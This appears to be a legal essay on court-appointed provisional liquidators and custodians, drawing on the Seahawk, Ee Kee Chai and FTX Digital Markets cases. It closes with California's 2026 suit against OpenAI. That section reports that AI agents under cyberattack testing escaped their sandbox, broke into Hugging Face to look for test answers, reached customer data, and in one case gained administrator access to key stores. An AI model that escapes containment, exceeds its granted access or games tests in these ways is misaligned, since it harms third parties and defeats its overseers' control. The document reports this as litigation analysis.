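The companies then tried again to end the provisional liquidations, but the court refused in February 2026 in *Krejci (liquidator) v Panella (No 6)* (Moore, 2026). The parties had filed 25 interim applications in a year, and the defendants had still not filed their defences. The companies pointed to the harm they were suffering, but the judge said this had been foreseeable when the court made the original orders, so it was not a new reason to reconsider them. A company that loses the first contested hearing may therefore remain under a custodian until trial, even if the trial is years away.

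### What an appointment does to a business

According to Norton Rose Fulbright, Lord Justice Rimer said in Rochdale that a company's business will almost inevitably cease after a court appoints a provisional liquidator, and that the damage is likely to be irreparable. Lord Justice Lewison agreed that the business "will usually grind to an instant halt".

Insolvency Service guidance told official receivers to have the company's bank account frozen as soon as the court made the order. Suppliers and staff then have to wait until the provisional liquidator arranges to pay them. Directors who pay a supplier themselves in the meantime take a serious risk. Taxation's *CRC v Munir & others, Chancery Division of the High Court* (2015) describes a company that made three payments to a supplier after its directors had lost control. HMRC took two directors and the company secretary to court over the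 payments, under an order that made obstructing the provisional liquidator a contempt of court.

Some contracts also contain default clauses, which let the other party end the deal if the company becomes insolvent or a court intervenes. Estates Gazette's *Re Dallhold Estates (UK) Pty Ltd* describes a company whose main asset included the lease of a 940-acre estate in Hertfordshire. The company would have lost the lease if a court had wound it up, so an English judge put it into administration instead. Since 2020, section 233B of the Insolvency Act has stopped most suppliers from ending their contracts merely because a company has a provisional liquidator. But lenders are exempt, and suppliers can still stop deliveries if the company does not pay for new ones.

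No court can make employees stay, and an AI developer would be especially vulnerable to losing them because its rivals would be eager to hire its engineers.

Justice Cheeseman was more optimistic than the English judges. She said the harm was manageable because provisional liquidators have a duty to preserve the status quo, which includes continuing any legitimate trade. The law may partly explain the difference. Prinsloo, McElhone and Schaffer note in *A 'drastic intrusion'* that an Australian provisional liquidator has a statutory power to carry on the company's business, whereas in England the powers depend on the court's order. Justice Cheeseman also had little evidence of harm before her. A small lender such as Marginata can probably survive a few quiet months more easily than a wholesaler that has to restock every week.

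Abbey Forwarding was put into provisional liquidation over an accusation that proved to be wrong. According to XXIV Old Buildings' *Company insolvency*, HMRC suspected the company of evading excise duty, assessed it for more than £5 million and had a provisional liquidator appointed, which closed the business down. The provisional liquidator sued the directors for misconduct and lost because there had been no evasion. HMRC still refused to withdraw the assessments, and the liquidator refused to appeal against them, so the directors had to get permission to appeal themselves. HMRC gave up two days before the hearing, and Abbey asked the court to assess what the appointment had cost it.

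## Seahawk China Dynamic Fund (2022–2023): who pays when an appointment is undone

Abbey Forwarding could ask a court to assess its losses because HMRC had given an undertaking in damages. Such a promise helps only the people it covers, and whom it covered became the main dispute in the litigation over Seahawk China Dynamic Fund, a solvent Cayman Islands investment fund. In February 2022 a judge put provisional liquidators in charge of the fund because its largest investor accused the man who ran it of dishonesty. Six months later, after a trial, the same judge found no dishonesty. The accused man asked for compensation, but the investor had promised to compensate only the fund.

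### The accusation

Hao Liang set up the fund in 2017 and held all its voting shares. Lau Chun Shun, whose mother founded the listed company Nine Dragons Paper, had about US$306 million in it, or 70% of its value, and his wife and relatives had another 18%. Lau's family also owned Gold Dragon, the Hong Kong firm that was formally the fund's investment manager. Liang was Gold Dragon's chief executive until its board suspended him in December 2021.

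Lau made two main allegations. He said Liang had secretly changed how the fund paid performance fees to take about US$20 million for himself. He also said Liang had assigned trades late, so that profitable ones went to funds that Liang and his wife controlled and loss-making ones went to Seahawk, which lost about US$8 million as a result.

A Hong Kong court had already forbidden Liang to pay himself the disputed fees, but he still controlled the portfolio. On Monday 7 February 2022 Lau filed a winding-up petition in the Cayman Islands and told Liang that he would ask the court to appoint provisional liquidators that Thursday. Cayman lawyers call this an application "ex parte on short notice", which means the other party can send a lawyer but has little time to prepare. Liang's barrister told the court that he was still taking instructions on a large volume of evidence, and suggested an adjournment.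 He could say that Liang disputed the allegations, but could not yet explain Liang's grounds for disputing them.

### The four hurdles

Cayman legislation lists the grounds for appointing a provisional liquidator, which section 135 of the English Act does not. Justice David Doyle had turned them into four hurdles in a 2021 case, as Campbells' *Cayman Court Clarifies The Test For The Appointment Of Provisional Liquidators* (2021) explains:

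1. Someone has filed a winding-up petition, and the court has not yet made a winding-up order.
2. The applicant has a right to apply, for example as a creditor or shareholder.
3. There is a prima facie case for winding the company up. The applicant's evidence must make a winding-up order likely, assuming that nobody has disproved it by this stage.
4. The appointment is necessary to prevent the dissipation or misuse of assets, the oppression of minority shareholders, or mismanagement or misconduct by the directors.

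Lau met the first two without difficulty. On the third, the judge said in *In the matter of Seahawk China Dynamic Fund* (Doyle, 2022) that he had not yet heard Liang's side, but that Lau had "easily" shown a prima facie case.

The argument over necessity was closer. Liang offered to accept restrictions on what he could do and to let an independent director join the board. Failing that, he would let the proposed liquidators act as inspectors, who could investigate the fund without running it. His barrister called provisional liquidation "a sledgehammer to crack a nut". Doyle thought the offers inadequate because Liang would still help manage the fund. In the 2021 case, Doyle had refused to appoint provisional liquidators partly because a lender had already replaced the company's board with an independent director by the morning of the hearing, whereas Liang was only offering to make a change.

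The judge also wanted a custodian for a practical reason. Some of the fund's brokers did not know whether to take instructions from Liang or from Gold Dragon, and this confusion would have harmed investors no matter who was telling the truth.

Another part of his reasoning is less convincing. He said that if Liang had nothing to hide, he should welcome an investigation by provisional liquidators as a chance to clear his name. But the same argument applies to anyone accused of fraud, and Liang's barrister had just warned that the appointment itself would damage his reputation.

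The provisional liquidators took over that day, but most of the people they had to deal with were in Hong Kong. The law firm Conyers (2022) reported that on 24 June, more than four months later, a Hong Kong judge confirmed their power to act for the fund there. By then the trial of the petition had begun.

### What the trial changed

Doyle heard the witnesses in June and dismissed the petition on 9 August. In a second judgment, also titled *In the matter of Seahawk China Dynamic Fund* (Doyle, 2022), he gave his reasons and rejected most of Lau's allegations.

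The fund owed the performance fees whatever Liang did, so Gold Dragon would have borne any loss from the new method of payment. Lau also accepted that Liang was entitled to a bonus of about US$50 million, far more than the US$20 million he was accused of trying to steal. The late trades broke regulatory guidance in Hong Kong, but Liang's colleagues had known about them, and when the judge asked for evidence of what the fund had lost, Lau's barrister had none. Lau's side put the loss on two of the trades at US$1.9 million. Liang said the other funds should have borne only about US$180,000 of it.

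Gold Dragon's own investigation into the trades had serious faults, and the judge compared it to a witch hunt. The executive who investigated never asked Liang for his explanation, and she hoped Lau would invest in her husband's fund.

The judge also found fault with Liang. He had held board meetings without telling Lau, a director, even though his lawyers had advised him to give notice, and the judge called parts of his evidence "wishful thinking". But these faults did not justify closing a solvent fund that had made US$380 million the year before. Lau could ask the fund to buy back his shares, and it had about US$224 million in cash. Liang's barrister had told the judge in February that Lau really wanted his money out early, and the judge now found that Lau had "grossly overstated his case from its very inception".

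The appointment ended on 18 August, after 27 weeks. Harneys says Lau had "wrongly" obtained it, mainly because of the allegation about fees. The law firm represented Liang, so it isn't neutral, but the judge's findings support it. A court that applies the third hurdle to evidence nobody has had time to challenge will sometimes appoint custodians over companies that have done little wrong. By the time the appointment ended, the provisional liquidators had at least written two reports on the fund's affairs, which was one reason Doyle thought no further investigation was necessary.

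### How an undertaking in damages works

*Mex Group Worldwide Limited v Stewart Owen Ford & Ors* (Griffiths, 2026) sets out the English rules. The applicant makes the promise to the court, so breaking it is contempt of court. If the applicant later loses, the court usually decides in two stages what to do.

The court first decides whether to enforce the applicant's promise. The applicant need not have done anything wrong, because somebody must bear the loss and the applicant chose to take the risk by asking for the order. Courts normally refuse only in special circumstances, such as long delay or bad conduct by the person claiming. The court then works out the loss at a hearing called an inquiry into damages. It asks roughly what the applicant would owe for breaking a contract not to restrict the other side. The Court of Appeal has said, in a case involving Abbey Forwarding's former directors,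 that there must be room for exceptions to this approach.

Proving a loss can be difficult. In the Mex case, the company that had obtained a freezing injunction told the Frankfurt Stock Exchange about it the day before the Court of Appeal ended the injunction against some of the defendants. The exchange stopped listing bonds issued by one of the other defendants, and two more defendants said this had cost them income from selling the bonds. They would have to show that the injunction, not the wider dispute, had reduced their income. In Singapore, Maniam (2025), in *CVK v CVO and others*, refused to order any compensation even though the court had ended the freezing order.

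### Who could claim from Lau

In February 2022 Lau had promised to pay for "any loss or damage suffered by the Company" if the petition failed and the court thought payment just. "The Company" meant the fund, and nobody asked Lau to promise anything to Liang.

| Who might have lost money | Kind of loss | Position under Lau's promise |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | Legal costs, missed or badly timed trades | Covered, if it could prove the loss |
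| Liang | Fees and damage to his reputation | Not mentioned |
| Other investors | A fall in the value of their shares | Not mentioned, though they would benefit indirectly if Lau paid the fund |
| The provisional liquidators | Unpaid fees and expenses | Lau had separately offered to pay these if the court ordered it |

Liang at first asked only for an inquiry into the fund's losses. He added his own losses in October 2023, more than a year after the appointment had ended. According to *Seahawk China Dynamic Fund* (Doyle, 2023), his barrister, Robert Levy, argued that Liang and Lau had been the real opponents. Two weeks after the appointment, the parties had agreed to treat the case as a dispute between the two men, with the fund as its subject. Levy said that the "usual" undertaking in such a case would cover Liang, so the court should treat Lau as having given that undertaking. He relied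 heavily on a textbook, *Gee on Commercial Injunctions*, which suggests that a court can add an undertaking that is missing because the applicant breached a duty to the court.

The judge pointed out that the textbook cited no authority for the broadest of these statements, and that an undertaking is not a court order that a judge can simply amend. In his ruling of 1 December 2023, he saw "a number of difficulties" with Levy's arguments. The headnote mentions directions for an inquiry into the fund's losses but not into Liang's. As worded, the promise allowed the fund to recover any loss it proved but gave Liang nothing to enforce.

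There is a good reason to hold applicants to the wording of their undertakings. Lau had to decide whether the order was worth the risk, and he might have decided differently if he had also been liable for damage to the career of a fund manager who earned tens of millions of dollars a year. Liang's barrister was in court when Lau gave the undertaking and could have asked for a wider one, but the barrister had only three days' notice and was busy trying to stop the appointment.

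By the figures Lau gave in 2022, he and his family held about 89% of the fund. If they kept their shares, most of any compensation he paid the fund would have belonged indirectly to them. An undertaking to compensate only the fund therefore gave Lau little reason to be careful. It also did not protect Liang, who had the most to lose from a false accusation.

The dispute continued into 2024, and on 30 January the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands gave judgment in *Seahawk China Dynamic Fund v Gold Dragon and Lau* (2024).

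### When the applicant cannot pay

An undertaking is also worth little if the applicant cannot afford to honour it. Courts start from the position that the promise should be unlimited. In *Hunt v Ubhi* (2023), the Court of Appeal in England set aside a freezing order because the provisional liquidator who obtained it had promised to pay only as much as he recovered for the creditors. HSF Kramer's *Freezing orders* (2023) explains that he had to show a good reason for the cap and did not. Collas Crill's *Limitless* reports that he obtained the order without notice on the day creditors filed their petition.

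Judges allow exceptions. In a 2025 case reported in No5 Chambers' *Case Digest August 2025 No. 13* (2025), the judge accepted an undertaking from liquidators capped at £200,000. A Cayman judge went further in the case of the cryptocurrency exchange Atom Holdings. The petitioners were ordinary customers who could not afford a credible undertaking, but the judge thought their application was otherwise good and appointed provisional liquidators anyway, according to Mondaq's *Grand Court Takes Novel Approach In Crypto Winding Up Proceedings*. If the petition had failed, Atom would have had nobody to claim compensation from, but the judge wound the exchange up in July 2023, so this did not matter.

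### Full and frank disclosure

The duty of full and frank disclosure is meant to prevent the wrong orders that an undertaking pays for afterwards.

The duty covers law as well as facts. An applicant must tell the judge about the defences the other side is likely to raise, weaknesses in the evidence, related court cases, and any milder measure that might be enough. It must also make reasonable enquiries beforehand, so it cannot avoid an awkward fact by not looking for it. It must draw the judge's attention to the important points rather than leave them somewhere in several volumes of documents. According to the textbook that Levy relied on, the applicant should also tell the judge about anything that affects which undertakings the court should require, including who else the order might hurt.

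Lau's lawyers devoted about ten pages of their written argument to disclosure, and the judge, Doyle, recorded that he had considered them. He still formed a much worse view of Liang than the evidence at trial supported. An applicant can give the court the other side's explanation only if it knows it, and Gold Dragon's investigator had never asked Liang for his.

*Ee Kee Chai v Chew Joo Song* (2006), a Singapore case, shows the consequences a breach can have. Ee owned about 40% of Asiana Investment, a property company. He accused a fellow director, Chew, and Chew's business associate of siphoning off its money, and persuaded a court to appoint provisional liquidators without notice. According to Legal Wires' *Ee Kee Chai v Chew Joo Song John and Others*, the court accepted that some of his evidence could have justified the appointment. But Ee had not given the first judge a full account of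 the company's background and finances, the shareholders' arrangement, or what the company had already done about its problems.

The court set the appointment aside and ordered Ee to pay the provisional liquidators' fees and expenses and the other two shareholders' costs. As in Seahawk, it also ordered an inquiry into the damage the appointment had done to the company, Asiana, but not into the losses of the people Ee had accused.

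Ee's complaint continued as an ordinary lawsuit, and the court ordered that the proceeds of Asiana's property sales go into an escrow account, where nobody could spend them without the court's permission. Asiana also had to deposit all its income in its bank account and send its directors monthly statements. Even without a custodian, these terms gave Ee much of the protection he had wanted, which suggests that the first judge might have chosen them if Ee had told the whole story.

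Courts sometimes keep an order despite a breach. They consider how much the missing information mattered, whether the applicant left it out deliberately, and what would happen if the order ended. In *Brink's Mat v Elcombe* (1988), the English Court of Appeal restored a freezing order that a judge had ended for non-disclosure, because the omissions were innocent and not important enough to justify ending it. Legal Wires also describes a Singapore case in which Parastate Labs, an investor, had failed to disclose material facts. The court still froze one defendant's assets, but only up to US$2.5 million, half of what Parastate had asked for. It reduced the amount mainly because the evidence that Parastate could honour its undertaking was weak.

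Courts are much less willing to forgive a deliberate omission. In the Mex case, the Court of Appeal agreed that the freezing injunction should end against three defendants, partly because the applicant had deliberately left things out. If courts routinely excused this, an applicant would have little to lose by hiding the other side's best points and hoping to keep the order after the omission was discovered.

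### When the government is the applicant

Lau had to give an undertaking because he was protecting his own investment. English courts usually don't require one from a public body that is enforcing the law.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, set out this rule in *Hoffmann-La Roche v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (1975). After an inquiry into the prices of the tranquillisers Librium and Valium, the government ordered the manufacturer to charge much less for them. The company said the order was invalid and that it would go back to its old prices. The government asked for an injunction, but would not promise to compensate the company for lost income if a court later found the order invalid.

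The Lords granted the injunction without an undertaking. Lord Reid reasoned that the price order was law until a court decided otherwise, and that the company had to show a very good reason why the government should pay for enforcing it. Like a private owner, the government would still normally have to give an undertaking if it went to court to protect its own property or contracts.

Sir Robert Megarry followed this approach in Highfield Commodities (1985). A minister who petitions in the public interest is enforcing the law, so the court does not normally require an undertaking. HMRC's position in Abbey Forwarding was different because it had petitioned as a creditor to collect a tax debt.

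The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *FSA v Sinaloa Gold* (2013). The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, had frozen the assets of a company it suspected of selling shares illegally. Barclays, which held some of the company's accounts, wanted the regulator to cover any losses the order caused to outsiders such as the bank. The regulator was willing to pay their compliance costs but not their other losses. The court sided with the regulator but said a judge could still require an undertaking if the circumstances called for one.

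If a regulator petitioned in the public interest to stop an AI developer's training run, this rule would probably excuse the regulator from paying for a mistaken pause. A rival or an investor who petitioned to stop the run would have to give an undertaking.

The case for the rule is that a regulator has a duty to act and gains nothing by it. If it had to risk its budget each time, it would be slowest to act against the largest companies, whose losses would be highest and whose misconduct might harm the most people. The law also does not generally compensate people for reasonable enforcement that turns out to be mistaken. For example, a defendant acquitted after months in custody usually receives nothing.

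The facts of Hoffmann-La Roche, in which Lord Wilberforce dissented, show why the rule can be unfair. The National Health Service was the main buyer of the drugs, so the state would save money at the company's expense under an order that might prove invalid. Even when the state has no such interest, a wrongly accused company pays for a precaution meant to benefit everyone. Taxpayers could share that cost far more easily than one company's owners and staff can bear it. The objection is strongest when a court appoints a provisional liquidator without notice, because the company has had no chance to correct the evidence and may never reopen.

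A company in this position can try to sue for misfeasance in public office. It would have to prove that an official abused a power deliberately or recklessly, so it would have no claim if the official made an honest mistake.

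## FTX Digital Markets (2022): taking custody of assets that insiders can move in minutes

The custodians in the earlier cases mostly had to secure bank accounts, records and investments held through brokers. They could show the court's order to a bank or broker, which would then take instructions from them. Cryptocurrency is harder to secure because there is often no such intermediary. A secret number called a private key controls each holding. Anyone who has the key can send the cryptocurrency elsewhere within minutes, and normally nobody can reverse the transfer.

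In November 2022 a court in the Bahamas put a provisional liquidator in charge of FTX Digital Markets, which helped run one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. The court acted on the day the regulator applied, but the provisional liquidator could not secure any substantial amount of cryptocurrency in the first 48 hours.

### The appointment

FTX Digital was a subsidiary of FTX Trading, an Antiguan company. Sam Bankman-Fried and his co-founders started the exchange in Hong Kong in 2019 and began moving its management to the Bahamas in 2021. The fullest account of what followed is FTX Digital Markets' *First Interim Report and Accounts of the Provisional Liquidators* (2023). FTX Digital had 83 employees, but the liquidators thought it might have more than 2.4 million customers.

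On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published the balance sheet of Alameda Research, a trading firm in the same group as FTX. Alameda owed FTX a large sum, and much of its wealth was in FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw, and on 8 November FTX stopped all withdrawals of cryptocurrency. The next day Ryan Salame, a director of FTX Digital, told the Securities Commission of The Bahamas that the company had sent customers' assets to Alameda without their consent.

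The Securities Commission of The Bahamas suspended FTX Digital's licence on 10 November and petitioned to wind up the company. The court appointed Brian Simms, a senior barrister, as provisional liquidator the same day. The Commission's announcement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Of The Bahamas Freezes Assets Of FTX* (2022), said the directors had lost their powers. Nobody could move the company's assets, or those it held for customers, without Simms's written approval.

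The order took away the insiders' authority to move tokens, but they still had the keys. Simms got employees to shut down trading and withdrawals on the exchange, but anyone with direct access to the wallets (the software or devices that hold the keys) could still move the tokens.

FTX also said that it had begun letting Bahamian customers withdraw their money because local regulators required it to. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas, in *Securities Commission Addresses FTX Statement on Bahamian Withdrawals* (2022), denied that it had authorised or suggested the withdrawals and warned that a liquidator might be able to claw the money back.

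### The thefts and the second order

On 11 November Bankman-Fried handed control of much of the group to John J. Ray III, an American restructuring expert. FTX Trading and 133 affiliates then filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, some that day and the rest on 14 November. Chapter 11 protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises or sells its assets. FTX Digital did not join them because it was already in provisional liquidation.

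Somebody began stealing tokens from the exchange that night. The Bahamian liquidators later put the loss at $323 million. The American managers put it at about $432 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *First Interim Report on FTX Failure*. The two figures may differ partly because the liquidators counted only thefts from the international exchange.

FTX's staff spent the night trying to move the remaining tokens out of the thief's reach. Blockworks' *New report shows ‘chaos’ during FTX hack last November*, which summarises a Wired investigation, reports that Gary Wang, a co-founder of FTX, sent between $400 million and $500 million in tokens to a small storage device that an outside adviser personally owned. The staff were waiting for the custody company BitGo to set up secure wallets, and the tokens went to BitGo in the morning. This was a poor way to hold so much money, but leaving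 the tokens where they were would probably have been worse.

The Securities Commission of The Bahamas was also worried, because Bankman-Fried had told it about the attacks and FTX Digital's employees were losing access to the exchange's servers. It explained in its *Securities Commission Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022) that it had decided liquidation alone was "not sufficient" to protect customers and creditors. It went back to court on 12 November and got permission to have the tokens moved to wallets it controlled, which it had set up with Fireblocks, another custody company.

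The Commission then told Bankman-Fried and Wang to make the transfers. It had just asked the court to end their management, but it had to rely on them because they could still move the tokens. Wang had now moved tokens for both sides within about a day, first to wallets arranged for the American managers and then to the Bahamian regulator's.

Lau had put his own money at risk in the Seahawk case, but on 21 November the court gave the Commission a right to recover what it had reasonably spent on safeguarding the tokens (Securities Commission of The Bahamas, 2022).

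### What the tokens were worth

The Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2022) said on 29 December that the tokens it had taken were worth more than $3.5 billion at market prices at the time of transfer. FTX's American managers valued the same tokens at about $300 million. The price of FTT, FTX's own token, was collapsing at the time, so any valuation that included it depended heavily on the price used and on whether anyone would have bought a large holding at that price.

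Bankman-Fried gave the liquidators a list of the tokens on 11 November, and Wang gave the Commission a second list two days later. The lists differed, and neither man explained how he had prepared his. The liquidators checked both against Fireblocks' records and the blockchain, the public ledger of token transfers. They could see where many tokens had gone but often could not tell which FTX company, or which customers, owned them.

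### What custody required in practice

#### Keys

The Block describes a report by FTX's American managers on the group's poor security for its keys. Nobody worked full-time on cybersecurity, which the group left to Wang and another executive, Nishad Singh. Keys to more than $100 million of tokens sat unencrypted on a server. Many employees could access other keys, some of which controlled billions of dollars. Many keys had no backup, so losing one would have meant permanently losing the tokens it controlled.

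A custodian in this position needs the engineers' help, since they may be the only people who can find a key, but can't safely leave them with access. Changing the office passwords does not help if someone has already copied the keys. The safest course is to send the tokens to new wallets whose keys the insiders have never seen, as the Commission did. Some tokens could not be sent directly and had to be destroyed and reissued in the new wallets. The Commission said this had not increased the number of tokens.

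One holding, $46.7 million in tokens issued by the company Tether, was easier to protect. Each token is meant to be worth one US dollar, and Tether kept some control over tokens it had already issued, so it could freeze them much as a bank freezes an account. The Commission had told Tether to freeze these tokens, and they were still frozen three months later.

#### People

Most of FTX Digital's foreign staff left the Bahamas around the time of the appointment. At least ten employees resigned, and some important witnesses would not answer questions because of the criminal investigations. The liquidators paid 33 employees for about eleven weeks, at a cost of $635,297, partly for help with the investigation and partly in case they could restart the business. They kept 16 of those employees after that.

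The FTX group's head of information technology worked for a different FTX company and was not immediately available, so the liquidators had to learn how the systems worked from employees in other departments.

#### Records

The exchange ran on Amazon's cloud servers. FTX Digital's staff kept their email and files with Google, their internal messages on Slack and their financial records in QuickBooks. FTX Digital had not registered any of these accounts in its own name and did not pay for them. Simms could lock the offices in Nassau, but the exchange's data was on servers that other FTX companies controlled.

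The court appointed two more provisional liquidators on 14 November, both from the accounting firm PwC, and their forensic investigators reached the offices the next day. The investigators secured or copied 83 laptops, desktops, phones and other devices, though they could not access some because of encryption. The liquidators then pieced together many of the company's records from copies that employees had happened to keep on their computers.

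The investigators arrived five days after the appointment and about three days after the thefts. To act with the surprise that England's official receivers aim for, the Commission would have needed to prepare new wallets, forensic specialists and a list of the people with keys before the hearing. It had little chance to do so because it petitioned a day after Salame's tip-off, but a regulator that already supervised an exchange could ask for much of this in advance.

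### Two courts, one set of computers

Around 12 November the American managers restricted access to FTX Digital's electronic records. At around the same time, they had staff revoke many FTX Digital employees' passwords. The Tribune, a Nassau newspaper, pointed out that this happened on the day the Bahamian court approved the transfer of tokens. It could not establish whether the two were connected, but thought control of the records would give Ray something to bargain with.

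In a court filing quoted in The Block's *Bahamas regulator defends FTX actions as bankruptcy tensions mount*, the American managers said they had "credible evidence" that the Bahamian government had directed unauthorised access to their systems. The Commission called the allegations inaccurate and said the thefts showed it had been right to act quickly.

The Bahamian court had authorised the transfer to protect the customers of a company licensed there, so in Nassau it could look like protective custody. But FTX's companies shared wallets and servers, and most of those companies were under the protection of the Delaware court, where the same transfer could look like an unauthorised seizure. Neither court could overrule the other.

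The Bahamian liquidators could not use their appointment effectively in the United States until an American court recognised it. They applied in New York on 16 November under Chapter 15, the part of American bankruptcy law that deals with foreign insolvencies. The next day the American managers asked for the case to move to Delaware, and the liquidators agreed on 22 November. Two American banks refused to hand over $143.2 million held in FTX Digital's name until a court had recognised the liquidators. The US Department of Justice seized the money at the end of December as part of its criminal case.

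The liquidators asked the Delaware court on 9 December to order the release of the exchange's trading data, staff emails and messages, shared files and accounts. The American managers objected. Their lawyers said the liquidators wanted "live, dynamic access" that would immediately pass to the Bahamian government, Bankman-Fried and Wang (Fortune, 2022).

Ray's team had good reason to be careful, because thieves had just emptied some of the wallets and Wang knew how the systems worked. But the refusal also kept the court's custodians away from the records of the company they were supposed to run. A neutral specialist could perhaps have given each side a copy of the data without giving either access to the working system.

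The table shows where the main assets stood when the liquidators for FTX Digital Markets reported to the court on 8 February 2023, almost three months after Simms's appointment.

| Asset | Amount | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens moved on the Commission's instructions | More than $3.5 billion, by the Commission's estimate | The Commission |
| Tokens stolen from the international exchange | $323 million | Unknown |
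| Tether tokens | $46.7 million | Tether, which had frozen them |
| Cash in American banks | $143.2 million | US Department of Justice |
| Cash in other banks | $76 million | The liquidators had received $21.5 million and were waiting for the rest |

The liquidators held only a small number of tokens and still did not have the exchange's data. The Commission said it was holding its tokens only until the court decided who should get them.

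### The cooperation agreement

The two sides signed an agreement on 6 January 2023. According to *FTX teams in U.S., Bahamas to coordinate crypto recovery efforts* (Hals and Knauth, 2023), the agreement resolved a dispute that had threatened the recovery of potentially billions of dollars.

The agreement divided up the work and left the main legal dispute open. Its terms appear in the papers attached to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Order (A) Approving the Cooperation Agreement* (2023):

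- The Bahamian liquidators would recover the assets in FTX Digital's name and the frozen Tether tokens. The American managers would recover everything not allocated to FTX Digital.
- Each side would share its information, subject to confidentiality terms.
- Each side would support recognition of the other's case in its own country's courts.
- The liquidators would lead the sale of the group's Bahamian property, but the American managers had to approve each sale. FTX Digital had paid for most of these buildings, while one of the companies in the American case owned them.
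- They would spend six months looking together for a way to restart or sell the exchange.

Apart from the property sales, neither side accepted that the other's court could decide any particular question. This is probably why they agreed so quickly, since a ruling on which court had authority over the tokens could have taken months and led to appeals. The agreement needed both courts' approval, and the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware approved it on 9 February. The Delaware court also recognised the Bahamian provisional liquidation.

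The provisional liquidation lasted exactly a year, ending with a winding-up order dated 10 November 2023 (Simms, 2024, *Fifth Affidavit of Brian Simms KC*). In December 2023, FTX Digital Markets (2023) announced a settlement that combined the two sides' assets so that they could repay customers together. The liquidators were still at work two years later, when they filed the *Twenty-Eighth Affidavit of Kevin Cambridge* (Cambridge, 2025).

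### Tokens and copies

The Commission's transfer worked because a token can be in only one wallet at a time. Once Wang had sent the tokens to the Commission, no one could move them with the old keys, and anyone could check the transfer on the blockchain. An AI model's weights, however, are ordinary computer files, so an engineer could hand them to a custodian and keep a working copy that no public ledger would show.

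## California v. OpenAI (2026): whether an American court could appoint a custodian

Many of the leading AI developers are American, so an application to take custody of a model would probably come before an American judge. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after AI agents it was testing broke into another company's computers. News reports do not mention a request for a custodian. But California law expressly allows a judge to appoint a receiver in this kind of case, and the state could request one without asking the court to close OpenAI down. An injunction is still much more likely.

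### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents running on these models were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. About 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face estimates that they were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. They seem to have been looking for the test answers, and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

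Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it, days later. A court order could not have helped during those days, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop.

OpenAI then paused some of its own work. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted its researchers' access to it, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also paused training of its most advanced models. On 25 September it paused training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training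 of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). That pause ended on 1 October, according to a summary of the state's complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

OpenAI stopped training for about a week and then resumed, which suggests that a short court-ordered pause would be workable. But OpenAI chose when to stop and decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

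### A demand to preserve the evidence

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, not including California's, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked OpenAI to keep eleven kinds of material, including everything about the attack, the unreleased model and any earlier break-ins, and warned that a court might penalise the company if it did not (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

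They also asked OpenAI to stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly. The letter was not a court order, but its wording was close to what an applicant would tell a judge: OpenAI's products "may pose an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm". On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced that Alabama, one of the fifteen, had followed up with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information.

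Preserving evidence and pausing a model require much the same thing, an encrypted copy of the weights that nobody runs. Deleting the model would destroy evidence that both sides need, and OpenAI could not get the model back if it won.

### California's complaint

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) The state relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public-nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

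Part of the case is about safety. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment, without their usual protections, even though it knew the models were dangerous. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

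The rest is about whether OpenAI was honest. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. It later told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reports. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in one case, agents got administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.

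The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance and give up any profits it made from them. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The total would be far higher if the judge counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. But the orders about future testing probably matter more than the money.

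OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have had similar incidents, but that would be a weak defence if OpenAI's own testing was unlawful. OpenAI's stronger argument against an urgent order is that it has already changed how it tests.

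The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI returned little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, whereas Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively.

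#### No reported request for an interim order

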